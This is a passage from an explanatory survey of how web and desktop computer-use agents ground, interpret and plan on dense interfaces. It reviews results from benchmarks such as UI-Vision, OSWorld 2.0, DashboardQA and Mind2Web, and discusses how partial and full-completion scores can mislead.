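Newer models score much higher overall. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* gives 80.1% for UI-Venus-2-27B, compared with 70.2% for the best model at launch. Refusal makes up 14.6% of the benchmark, so a model that never refused could score at most 85.4%. It would need about 94% on everything else, including reasoning, to reach 80.1%. UI-Venus-2-27B therefore probably refuses some impossible requests, but the overall score doesn't show how many.

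Overall scores also vary between reports. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.3% at the benchmark's launch, but *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists it at 55.1%. The whole gap could come from a change in how often the model refused, or from differences in prompts or image settings.

### Does knowledge have to come before procedure?

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Cogreasoner*, argue that a web agent must learn what elements are and mean before it can learn how to complete tasks. They divide this learning into three stages:

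1. Factual training covers an element's type and name, and the immediate result of clicking it.
2. Conceptual training covers an element's function and the purpose of the whole page.
3. Procedural training covers choosing actions, closing pop-ups and completing tasks.

The Web-CogBench paper trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 81,000 factual, 62,000 conceptual and 27,000 procedural examples, then repeated the training with some stages left out. Web-CogBench, the paper's own benchmark, has 876 questions. In the "understanding" questions, the model describes elements and pages. In the "exploring" questions, it infers a user's goal, closes pop-ups and chooses single actions.

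| Training stages | Understanding | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 77.9 |
| Procedural only | 46.4 | 78.0 |
| Factual and procedural | 53.5 | 82.3 |
| Conceptual and procedural | 69.7 | 81.4 |
| All three | 74.1 | 85.0 |

Procedural training alone barely changed the exploring score, while adding either kind of knowledge raised it by 3 to 4 points. This supports the claim that knowledge helps with procedure. But the training set that combined procedure with both kinds of knowledge had about six times as many examples as the one with procedure alone, so some of the gain may come from extra training on web pages of any kind.

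The effect of conceptual training was smaller on live websites. Guo and colleagues report results for four sites from WebVoyager: Amazon, Cambridge Dictionary, Coursera and GitHub. Average success was 14.9% with procedural training alone, 27.3% with factual training added, and 30.2% with conceptual training added as well. With conceptual training, success rose on Cambridge Dictionary and GitHub but fell on Coursera and on Amazon, where it went from 29.3% to 19.5%.

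Changing how the model reasoned made a larger difference. When the model had to write down what was on the page, then what that meant, and then what to do, average success rose from 30.2% to 42.9%. The published overall scores rise more, from 25.4% to 42.9%, but the lower one doesn't match the average of the four listed sites, so the two probably cover different sets of tasks.

The second step of that written reasoning is itself semantic interpretation. The model may have gained useful concepts in training but applied them only when the format required it. Testing this would require using the same format with a model that had no conceptual training, and the published comparisons don't include that combination.

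These comparisons change which examples the model sees, not their order, so they don't test whether knowledge has to come first. Guo and colleagues did compare staged training with training on all the examples mixed together, but they report only differences in behaviour, not success rates. The model with mixed training tended to give up searching sooner. Without success rates, the case for a fixed order is weak, though the case for including factual knowledge is much better.

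### The border with layout

An agent can follow the request "click the button above Exit" using position alone, by finding the word "Exit" and looking up, without knowing what the button does. To follow "Save my work", it has to know which button saves, wherever that button is. To follow "Cancel the Lyon order", it has to know both which icon cancels an order and which row contains the Lyon order.

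The two abilities can differ within one model. In the VenusBench-GD table, Qwen3-VL-8B and GTA1-32B are almost equal on position, but GTA1-32B is 19 points better on function. *AutoGUI-v2* tested eleven models on finding a region of the screen from either a description of it or its function, and all eleven did worse with functions. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.4%, and that of UGround-V1-7B from 88.5% to 64.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, from 77.8% to 77.6%. It was also among the best at explaining what elements do, although Qwen3-VL-32B was better at locating them. A model that correctly explains an element's function may therefore still fail to find that element.

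Position can also carry meaning. Shi and colleagues give the example of a travel page where the relative positions of two cities show which is the departure and which is the arrival. A layout map can record that one city is to the left of the other, but the agent still needs to know which position indicates the departure.

The same problem arises with the toolbar on the order page. Suppose the toolbar's crossed circle cancels every selected order, while the one in row 31 cancels a single order. An agent that assigns the toolbar icon to row 31 and clicks it has made a layout error. If it correctly locates the icon in the toolbar but predicts that clicking it will cancel only the Lyon order, the error is semantic.

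## Solving practical tasks on dense pages

Even if an agent can find the crossed circle in row 31 and interpret it as a button that cancels an order, it still has to work out which row holds the order the user means. To do so, it must choose which parts of the page to look at, narrow down the table, combine values from different cells, track how the page changes after each click, and check the result.

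### From first view to verified cancellation

The user's request was to "cancel the most recent unshipped order from Lyon". One careful way to do this has seven steps:

1. **Decide what matters.** The agent needs the city, status and date of every order, and can ignore customer names. It also checks whether the list has a second page, which could contain a newer order from Lyon.
2. **Narrow the table.** It types "Lyon" into the city field of the filter panel.
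3. **Check the filter.** The table should now have three rows, all from Lyon. If the agent captures the screen before the page updates, it still sees forty rows and may wrongly conclude that the filter failed.
4. **Combine the values.** The newest of the three orders has already shipped, so the agent picks the later of the other two, dated 9 March.
5. **Update the position.** The order from row 31 is now in the third row, so its cancel icon has moved up from y = 852 to y = 180. A click at the old position would land below the table. The order number is a safer thing to remember, because filtering doesn't change it.
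6. **Cancel the order.** The agent clicks the crossed circle, compares the order number in the confirmation dialog with the one it remembered, and confirms.
7. **Check the result.** It opens the order and looks for the status "Cancelled". A missing row isn't enough evidence, because archiving an order also removes it from the list.

Filtering and sorting leave the agent fewer rows to search through, which helps more as the table grows. But they can also introduce errors. For example, an agent that sorted the Lyon orders from newest to oldest and always took the first row would wrongly choose the shipped order.

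### Questions about linked charts

An agent needs all of these steps to use a dashboard, which is a page of charts with controls such as filters, tabs and dropdown menus. The charts are often linked, so choosing a country in one menu can change every chart on the page. *DashboardQA* (Kartha, Masry and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 112 public dashboards made with the charting program Tableau. To answer a question, an agent may have to set a filter, switch tabs, read the updated chart and calculate a ratio.

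The agents worked in a full-screen browser and had at most 25 steps for each of the 292 tasks. Numerical answers counted as correct if within 5% of the true value. The table shows accuracy for three of the stronger agents, one of which was tested with two kinds of input. In the Jedi-7B column, GPT-4o plans the actions and Jedi-7B, a grounding model, locates the elements.

| Question type | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, screenshots | Gemini 2.5 Pro, screenshots and accessibility tree | GPT-4o with Jedi-7B, screenshots | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, screenshots |
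|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 80 | 15.0% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Factual | 74 | 10.3% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 26.5% |
| Hypothetical | 65 | 7.7% | 39.3% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| Several dashboards | 46 | 8.7% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Conversation of 3 to 7 questions | 27 | 22.2% | 51.2% | 49.5% | 29.6% |
| All | 292 | 11.9% | 38.7% | 33.1% | 22.7% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The multiple-choice scores overstate the models' ability, since guessing among four or five options would give 20 to 25%.

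Locating elements was a major obstacle. GPT-4o got 11.5% of answers right when it worked from screenshots alone, and still only 33.1% when Jedi-7B located the elements for it.

Questions about several dashboards were the hardest, and the number of steps doesn't fully explain why. Gemini with the accessibility tree scored 50.6% on tasks that took a person one or two steps, 32.2% on those that took three to five, and 28.9% on longer ones, but only 15.2% on questions about several dashboards. Having to carry values from one page to another, or match charts with different designs, probably also makes these questions harder.

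Kartha and colleagues also studied 20 cases in which at least one of the two best agents had failed or run out of steps. Both agents often lost track of their plans. In one run, the agent had everything it needed by step 9 but repeated earlier actions until it reached the step limit. Other runs failed because the agent misread a chart with several lines, misremembered a year, or captured the screen before the dashboard had updated.

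The error count for the whole benchmark, which covers using controls, using charts and planning, was 134 for Gemini and 58 for GPT-4o with Jedi-7B, although the second agent got more answers wrong. Those 58 errors can account for less than a third of its failures, so the counts are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong.

### Reading a chart or querying its data

In *VACP*, Stähle, Gyarmati and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents improve when they don't have to read charts from the screen. VACP (Visual Analytics Context Protocol) is software that a developer adds to a page of charts. It gives an agent a description of the page's current state, a list of available actions, and direct ways to carry out those actions and query the data behind a chart.

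The test used 15 short tasks on five interactive web pages, including a map of flights and a chart of car specifications. Each of four models attempted every task three times. When the models received both screenshots and the DOM, success rates ranged from 28% to 73% across models. The browser drew most of the charts on a canvas, so their data didn't appear in the DOM. The agents often failed to explore all the relevant data or gave up after several attempts to use a control.

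The success rate was 97% with VACP alone, without screenshots or the DOM, and 89% with simpler tools written for each page. Putting a description of the page's state in the DOM, where the agent had to find it, raised the success rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. Agents evidently benefited much more from being able to request the information and act on it directly than from having it somewhere in the page code.

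Agents that couldn't query the data did better with screenshots, the DOM and VACP's actions than with screenshots and the DOM alone. But they still did worse at identifying values than at other tasks, because they couldn't read the values precisely.

Stähle and colleagues also report that agents misread values on two tasks with cluttered charts, either by estimating them or by relying on the wrong data points. But they report these errors for the agents with the simpler tools, which they say had no screenshots, so it isn't clear that visual clutter was the cause.

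Seven people, six of them experts in visualisation or interface design, completed 85.7% of the tasks using the ordinary pages. They found the flight map hard because its lines overlap. Those who pointed at a mark to see its exact value were more accurate than those who estimated it from the axes. Stähle and colleagues then clarified some tasks before giving them to the agents, so the human and agent scores aren't strictly comparable.

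The 97% suggests that the models could plan these short tasks once reading and acting became easy. But VACP can also filter data and do arithmetic for the agent, so the figure doesn't measure planning alone. VACP also works only where a developer has installed it, which took about 40 lines of code for charts made with standard libraries and 395 for a custom chart.

### When the chart itself misleads

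An agent can read every label on a chart correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, bars for 92 and 96 look almost equal on an axis that starts at zero, but if the axis starts at 90, the second bar is three times as tall as the first. An agent that judges by height may then treat a small difference as an urgent one.

*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests how misleading charts affect web agents' choices, using MISVIS-AgentBench, a set of 140 matched pairs of web tasks. In each task, the agent reads a dashboard, then chooses and submits an action on a form, such as sending one region for priority review. The two versions have the same request, pages and choices, but one has a clear chart and the other has a misleading chart from which the agent can still work out the right answer. One wrong action on the form matches the mistake that the misleading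 chart encourages, and another doesn't address the decision.

The table gives success rates for some of the 13 models tested. The last column shows how often a model succeeded on both versions of the same task.

| Model | Clear chart | Misleading chart | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% | 45.7% |
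| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% | 34.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% | 34.3% |
| Average of all 13 | 77.4% | 43.2% | 39.6% |

Models that did well with clear charts could still do much worse with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score with clear charts but lost 42 points when the charts were misleading, while the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 16 and ended up level with it.

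In 689 cases, a model succeeded with the clear chart and failed with the misleading one. In 616 of these (89%), it chose the wrong action that the misleading chart suggested. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that misleading charts steer agents rather than merely confuse them. That is probably right, but the pattern would be likely anyway, because the form offers only one other wrong action, which is irrelevant to the decision. The drop in success between matched clear and misleading versions is stronger evidence that the misleading charts caused the failures.

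Some agents caught their own mistakes. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected "Groundwater". It then wrote down the actual shares, 41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater, and changed its choice before submitting the form. Writing out the values may help, but there are too few successful runs to tell how often it works.

A general warning about misleading charts raised six models' average success with these charts only from 40.8% to 45.6%, still far below the 76.4% they achieved with clear ones. In a separate agent system that used GPT-5.4, instructions for verifying chart evidence led the system to solve 20 tasks it had previously failed, but also to fail 17 it had previously solved.

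### People and an agent on the same interfaces

*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared an autonomous agent with AI-assisted people on tasks in two complex web interfaces: DataVoyager, for exploring data through charts, and TensorFlow Playground, for building small neural networks.

Researchers watched nine people use crowded interfaces without help and recorded 159 moments when someone got stuck. In 31 cases, the person couldn't find something. In 63, they didn't know what an element was or why the page had behaved as it did. In 50, they didn't know how to carry out an action or what to do next. The other 15 involved things the interface couldn't do. People, like web agents, evidently have trouble with layout, meaning and problem solving on crowded interfaces.

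Hao and colleagues then built DOMSteer, a browser extension that changes the page to help its user. It can highlight a control, add an explanation or move related items together. Twelve other people each did four tasks with DOMSteer and four with a chat assistant in a side panel. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, attempted all eight tasks on its own six times:

| Who did the tasks | Correct results |
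|---|---|
| People with DOMSteer | 48 of 48 (100%) |
| People with a chat assistant | 44 of 48 (91.7%) |
| Autonomous agent | 38 of 48 (79.2%) |

The agent was significantly faster than either group. People took about three minutes per task with DOMSteer and four with the chat assistant.

All twelve people had help, so these results don't show how an agent compares with unaided people. The agent's ten errors may also come from only a few tasks. If it failed one task in all six runs, that task would account for most of them. The difference in accuracy between DOMSteer and the chat assistant was small enough to be due to chance.

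Content that extends beyond the screen can lead to reasoning errors. Some people asked to find the most fuel-efficient car made a bar chart too long to fit on the screen, and gave the wrong answer because they compared only the visible bars. An agent working from screenshots could make the same mistake on the order page by choosing the newest Lyon order in view without scrolling to the rest.

### Finding information and presenting it

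Some tasks require the agent to create a document. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* with KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which the agent searches live websites and presents what it finds in Google Docs, Sheets or Slides. One task is to make a seven-slide presentation on the history of video games, with each section's image on the right and its source in the lower-left corner.

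Gill and colleagues estimate that a person would need more than two hours for an average task. Each result goes through about 25 checks of its facts, formatting, structure and layout. The best agent, Perplexity's AI browser Comet running Claude Opus 4.7, passed 64.7% of the checks but fully completed only three tasks (2.7%), all of them text documents. No other agent completed any task.

Partial scores could be high even when the result was useless. One set of slides made by Comet passed 59% of the checks, but Gill and colleagues describe it as a visual mess. The agent can still get credit for finding the right facts and images.

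Comet passed 83.2% of the checks that compared exact values and 65.2% of those that measured positions and overlaps. It passed only 60.8% of the checks on document structure, but 84 of the 124 failures there came from a single original task. Search wasn't reliable either, as Comet passed about two thirds of the checks on retrieved information, almost the same as its overall rate. The results support the claim that agents often produce unusable documents, but they don't show that finding the information was easy.

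Both the input and the harness made a large difference to the results. In an open-source harness, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.6% of the checks with accessibility trees alone and 39.1% when it also had screenshots. In Comet, the same model passed 64.7% of them.

The full-completion score is sensitive to grading mistakes because one wrong check can fail a task. The automatic grader agreed with an expert on 82 of 100 sampled judgements. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) found that 15.3% of 150 failure verdicts on other benchmarks were wrong.

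*CAP* tests a similar mix of skills across several websites. It describes each site's functions, its complicated controls and what an agent must see to use them, then combines these parts into 420 tasks on 108 real websites. This links each part of a task to a particular operation on a particular site. The paper reports low success rates and identifies interactions that depend heavily on perception as a major bottleneck.

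### Long computer tasks in late 2026

Agents now do well on short computer tasks. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of mostly brief desktop tasks. These scores count only final results. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) found a lower score for Claude Opus 5 when counting the subgoals it met along the way.

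Longer tasks remain much harder. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026 by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents work with desktop programs and 31 specially hosted websites, including email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent combines receipts, bank records and an earlier report to file an expense claim, and a new email may change what it has to do.

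Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and Epoch AI, a research group, describes two ways to score them. Full completion counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, its partial score would be 97%, but it would fully complete only about 44% of tasks (0.97²⁷).

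This difference explains a misleading jump in the reported scores. The best agent in June, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks. In August, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) gave a partial score of 73% as the "success rate" for Sai, an agent made by Simular. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists Sai's full-completion score as 28.3%.

| Agent | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran the test |
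|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, which also helped create the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks that run offline |
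| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Agents can rank differently on the two measures. Sai has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3, but it fully completes fewer tasks than either.

The best full-completion score has risen from 20.6% to 41.7%, but the size of the real improvement is uncertain. The 41.7% comes from a run by Anthropic, whose changes may have made the tasks or grading easier or harder. Without that run, the highest score is 32.0%. The benchmark's developers also revised the tasks and grading in August, so the other scores aren't all directly comparable either.

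The models tested in June did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that would take more than 163 minutes. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents usually handled individual actions well but forgot requirements, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing mistakes. On the order page, an agent with these weaknesses could miss a new Lyon order that arrived while it was working, or never notice that it had archived an order instead of cancelling it.

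This seems to conflict with DashboardQA and *CAP*, where reading and operating the page was a major obstacle. The difference may be partly because agents on OSWorld 2.0 can often work without using the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct access to software, and it did worse when a requirement appeared only in the visible interface. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the graphical interface. A high score on OSWorld 2.0 is therefore good evidence that an agent can manage long tasks, but weaker evidence that it can read a dense page.

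## Separating the abilities with matched tests and supplied answers

When an agent cancels the wrong order, its final score shows only that it failed. To find out which ability was missing, researchers can ask the model separate questions about the same screen. They can also give it the correct result of one stage, such as the position of every element, and check whether it then succeeds.

For the order page, separate questions might look like this:

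| Ability | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layout tagging | Which row contains the icon centred at (1,880, 852)? | Row 31 |
| Semantic interpretation | What does the outlined icon do? | It cancels the order |
| Practical problem solving | One Lyon order from 3 March hasn't shipped, one from 12 March has, and one from 9 March hasn't. Which is the most recent unshipped order? | The one from 9 March |

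The third question states the facts in words, so a model can't fail it by misreading the screen. If a model gets the other two right but answers that the icon hides the row, it probably hasn't learned what the icon means. This reasoning works best when the questions are matched, meaning they cover the same screens and ideally the same elements. Otherwise, a low score on one kind of question may only reflect harder screens.

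### Names, functions and positions in UI-Vision

UI-Vision, a benchmark by Nayak and colleagues, has three tasks based on screenshots from 83 open-source desktop programs. A few of the programs are web browsers, but they supply only 56 of the 1,772 elements that models must find by name.

In the first task, element grounding, the model clicks one element. The instructions come in three forms:

- **Name (1,772 questions):** The instruction gives a short label, such as "crop tool".
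- **Function (1,772 questions):** The instruction gives a purpose, such as removing a data series from a chart. GPT-4o wrote these from the label and a screenshot with the element marked, and people checked them.
- **Position (1,935 questions):** The instruction names one element and asks for its nearest neighbour above, below, to the left or to the right. A program worked out the answers from the bounding boxes.

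In layout grounding, the model being tested draws a box around a whole region, such as the formatting tools. A language model proposed the regions by grouping labelled elements, and people kept 311 of them. The score is the average IoU, the overlap measure also used for layout tagging.

In action prediction, the model receives a goal, a screenshot and the previous actions, and must give the next action. The task covers 3,191 actions. A click counts as correct if it lands within a fixed distance of the recorded click, equal to the average size of an element in the dataset.

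The table shows some of the launch results from 2025. A dash means that Nayak and colleagues report no score.

| Model | Name | Function | Position | Layout (IoU × 100) | Click recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | 31.4% | 30.5% | 14.7% | – | – |
| UI-TARS-7B | 20.1% | 24.3% | 8.4% | – | 19.7% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 12.2% | 11.2% | 3.7% | 28.2 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 30.8 | 13.0% |
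| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 20.0 | 4.4% |

The best scores were 25.5% for element grounding (UI-TARS-72B's average over the three forms), an IoU of 30.8 for layout and 19.7% for click recall. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best layout score but almost never hit individual elements. It could apparently locate a toolbar roughly but not click its buttons, although regions are also much larger targets.

These low scores don't measure how often the models would miss on ordinary screens. Nayak and colleagues deliberately favoured small elements, and they used four leading models to find hard cases, which they then balanced with easier ones.

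Only the name and function questions are closely matched, because they have the same target elements. The target of a position question is a neighbouring element, so both the target and the wording change. A larger share of the position questions also come from creative programs, which have the most crowded screens, but this explains little of the gap in scores. If the name questions had the same mix of programs, UI-TARS-72B's score on them would fall only from 31.4% to about 30%, still twice its score on the position questions.

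Even the name questions involve some semantic interpretation. To find the crop tool in the image editor GIMP, a model has to know what the tool's icon looks like. UI-TARS-72B found 34.6% of named elements in common programs but 20.8% in rarer ones, such as the mapping program QGIS. Unfamiliar icons are a likely reason, though the rarer programs may also have denser screens.

The earlier finding that accuracy drops on crowded screens holds for all three tasks. UI-TARS-72B found 51.2% of named elements in entertainment programs and 21.9% in creative ones. The regions Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted overlapped less with the correct ones when a screenshot contained more elements. In action prediction, UI-TARS made errors on 85% of steps in creative programs and 72% in educational ones. Smaller elements may again be part of the cause.

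Newer models score much higher. *CUA-Suite* (2026) reported a new best average of 47.7%, from MAI-UI-32B, and *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* later reported 53.2% for UI-Venus-2-9B. Xie and colleagues found that GroundGUI-8B scored 20.8 points higher than its base model.

Scores on position have improved less. According to *CUA-Suite*, the top models approach 60% on name and function but still do poorly on position. If MAI-UI-32B is one of them, its average implies a position score of only about 25 to 30%. GUI-Cursor scored 35.0% on name, 31.2% on function and 12.1% on position in the comparison in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026).

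*BiGrounder* (2026) suggests that different training can help. Its 4-billion-parameter model learned both to locate elements from descriptions and to describe them. It averaged 46.6%, compared with 26.9% for the model it started from, with the largest relative gain on position.

### Two tests that include web pages

*WebMMU* (2025) has 6,102 questions about screenshots of real websites in English, French, German and Spanish, with separate questions for comprehension, reasoning and action. Comprehension questions ask for something visible, such as the number of logos in a "Featured Brands" section. Reasoning questions require several steps, such as adding up the prices of all the cameras in a table. Action questions ask how to do something on the page, and many require the position of the right control.

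| Model (English questions) | Comprehension | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7% | 68.2% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.1% | 48.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.8% | 43.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.4% | 35.2% | 30.8% |

On these scores, o1 understood pages far better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but was much worse at acting on them. The scoring exaggerates this contrast. A judge model marked each answer, and questions about where to click required an exact bounding box. When people rechecked 100 answers, they agreed with the judge on 89. In most of the other 11, people accepted an answer that identified the right link without an exact box. Some of o1's failures may therefore be cases where it chose the right control but didn't give precise coordinates.

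WebMMU's three kinds of question also use different elements, so they aren't matched as closely as UI-Vision's names and functions. Because each question comes with a single image, WebMMU can't test whether a model would scroll, open a menu or detect that its last click had failed.

*MMBench-GUI* covers phones, desktops and the web, and has four levels:

| Level | What the model does | Size |
|---|---|---|
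| 1. Content understanding | Answers multiple-choice questions about a screenshot | 3,582 questions |
| 2. Element grounding | Clicks the element that an instruction describes | 3,574 instructions |
| 3. Task automation | Completes a task in one application | 719 tasks |
| 4. Task collaboration | Completes a task across several applications | 248 tasks |

The second level reuses the first level's screenshots, so the two are matched by screen. The third and fourth levels take most of their tasks from other benchmarks, including WebArena for the web, so an agent's success at those levels can't be compared screen by screen with its answers at the first two.

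The second level contains a useful comparison of its own. For each element, one instruction describes its appearance and position, such as a circular icon with a magnifying glass. Another describes its function, such as searching for recent posts, without saying what it looks like or where it is. On web pages, the stronger models lost 20 to 25 points when they had only the function:

| Model | Appearance and position | Function |
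|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-72B | 90.7% | 65.9% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 88.7% | 64.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 88.1% | 68.5% |

This seems to conflict with UI-Vision, where UI-TARS-72B did almost equally well with names and functions. The difference probably comes from the easier instruction in each pair. A description of a magnifying glass gives the icon's appearance, so the model can locate it without interpreting the symbol. With the label "crop tool", the model still has to connect the name with an icon. A test of semantic interpretation therefore needs a comparison instruction that removes the need to interpret.

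Newer models score well at this level overall. *BiGrounder* reports 87.5% for its 4-billion-parameter model, compared with a best score of 74.3% at launch.

### What separate scores can't show

Categories often overlap. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, introduced OSWorld-G, a grounding test with 564 examples from desktop screens. They list how many examples need each ability:

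| Ability | Examples | UI-TARS-72B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 268 | 69.4% |
| Element recognition | 337 | 60.6% |
| Layout understanding | 252 | 62.9% |
| Fine-grained manipulation | 154 | 45.6% |
| Refusal | 54 | 0% |

The counts add up to 1,065, almost twice the number of examples. If the 54 refusal examples have no other label, the remaining 510 have about two labels each. For example, one instruction is to click the quantity of the product with a certain date and time. This requires matching text, following a table's rows and columns, and clicking accurately on a small cell. A single miss can therefore lower several scores. UI-TARS-72B's 62.9% on layout understanding is its accuracy on examples that involve layout, and some of its failures on them may have had other causes.

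Scores may also be in different units. In UI-Vision, 25.5% is the share of clicks that hit their targets, and 30.8 is an average overlap between predicted and correct regions, equal to an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.308. A model could get that average by outlining 31% of regions perfectly and missing the others, or by scoring an IoU of about 0.31 on every region. Subtracting one score from the other therefore doesn't show how much better a model is at layout.

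The same problem arises within MMBench-GUI. At the first level, a correct answer to a question with m options earns (m − 1)/m points. The questions have four to six options, so a perfect model would score between 75 and 83.3 out of 100. InternVL3-72B's 79.2 on the easy questions may therefore be close to perfect, while its 72.2% at the second level leaves more than a quarter of the targets missed. (On easy questions about iPhone and iPad screens, the published score is 83.6, slightly above the supposed maximum, so the formula may not match the scoring exactly.)

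Averages can also hide which items a model got right. UI-TARS-72B found about 556 elements by name in UI-Vision and about 540 by function. These could be nearly the same elements, or the model could have found many by one description and missed them by the other. The second pattern would suggest that it had trouble linking names to functions. Researchers need the result for each element to tell which pattern occurred.

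Finally, a model can pass a test of one ability and still fail to use it in a task, because the test question prompts the model to use that ability and a real task doesn't. For example, a model may correctly explain that "Packed" means unshipped when asked, but never check the status column while looking for an order. Similarly, the commercial agents that Nam and colleagues tested usually understood the user's goal but often didn't look for the evidence they needed.

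### Giving the model one correct answer

A supplied answer replaces the model's own result at one stage, and the model does the rest of the task itself. If success rises, errors at that stage were causing some of the failures. On the order page, the supplied answers might be:

- **Layout:** the box and type of every element, grouped by row, with no explanation of the icons.
- **Meaning:** a note that the crossed circle cancels an order, the lidded box archives it, and "Packed" means that it hasn't shipped.
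- **Plan:** an instruction to find every unshipped Lyon order, compare the dates and cancel the latest.

None of these hints should mention row 31. A hint that gives away the target lets the agent succeed without using any of the three abilities, so testers could no longer tell which one it had been missing.

It is hard to supply only one kind of information. Xie, Deng and colleagues rewrote every OSWorld-G instruction so that someone with little knowledge of software could follow it. "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. Models generally did better with the new wording, which suggests that some of their errors came from missing knowledge. But the new wording also gives the button's location, so part of the gain may come from help with layout. UI-Venus-2-27B now scores 79.1% on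 the rewritten instructions, but that score doesn't show how well it would do with the original ones.

Fixing one stage can also reveal a limit in another. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) tested an agent that had to respond very quickly to changes on a screen. The agent prepared a tree of possible changes in advance, with a response to each, and a separate observer then chose the matching branch. When a perfect observer replaced the real one, successes rose from 12 to 22 out of 42. The other 20 trials failed because of the tree, which didn't include the actual change in 10 trials and had an invalid format in the other 10.

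Researchers can also add errors to a supplied answer to measure how much they matter. *PRISM* (2026) did this for agents in simulated physical environments, not on computer screens. With a correct list of visible objects, GPT-5.2 completed 74.0% of 45 tasks. Randomly removing 20% of the objects lowered success to 72.0%, and removing 40% lowered it to 64.0%. Success was lower still, at 62.0%, when a vision-language model made the list. *PRISM* attributes this to systematic errors, since a model that misses the same kind of object every time can't recover by looking again. A web agent that never detects small icons would have the same problem, so deleting random elements from a page map would probably understate the effect of real layout errors.

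### Planning and grounding on Mind2Web

In *From Grounding to Planning*, Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) used supplied answers to test whether web agents fail because they choose the wrong next step or because they choose the right one but can't find the page element for it. They ran the test on Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks that people carried out on real websites.

They started with 1,000 randomly chosen steps. They removed those in which the target had no name or looked the same as another element in the description, which left 777. Then they tested the steps in two ways:

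1. In the grounding test, the model received the action and the element's name, such as "Click Submit", and had to choose the element from a list. The list came from the page code, and a screenshot showed the candidates with numbered marks.
2. In the planning test, the model received only the user's overall goal and the previous actions, and had to choose the next element itself. This test used only the 703 steps on which the best method had succeeded in the grounding test.

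GPT-4o chose the right element in about 90% of cases when it was given the step, but in at most 49% when it had to work out the step itself. Shlomov and colleagues concluded that the main limit was planning rather than grounding. They traced about half of the remaining grounding errors to problems in the dataset, such as instructions too vague to identify one element.

They then made the planning test easier by guaranteeing that the correct element was in the list and shortening the list:

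| Number of candidates | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 2 | 86.1% |
| 5 | 75.3% |
| 10 | 70.4% |
| 20 | 63.7% |
| 30 | 62.3% |
| 50 | 57.8% |
| All on the page | 47.4% |

Guessing explains some of the higher scores on short lists, since a random choice between two elements is right half the time. If the model either identifies the right element or guesses at random, it would have identified about 72% of the elements without guessing when given two candidates, and 57% when given fifty. Longer lists therefore seem to make the choice harder, even when they always include the right element.

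Asking the model to write a short plan at the start of each task raised its best score only from 49.1% to 51.7%. Shlomov and colleagues suspect the models lacked knowledge of how particular sites work, and that better reasoning alone wouldn't be enough.

Their "planning" includes semantic interpretation as well as practical problem solving. The grounding test supplied the element's name, so the model didn't have to work out which element served the user's purpose. The planning test required both abilities, so the drop from 90% to 49% could come from either.

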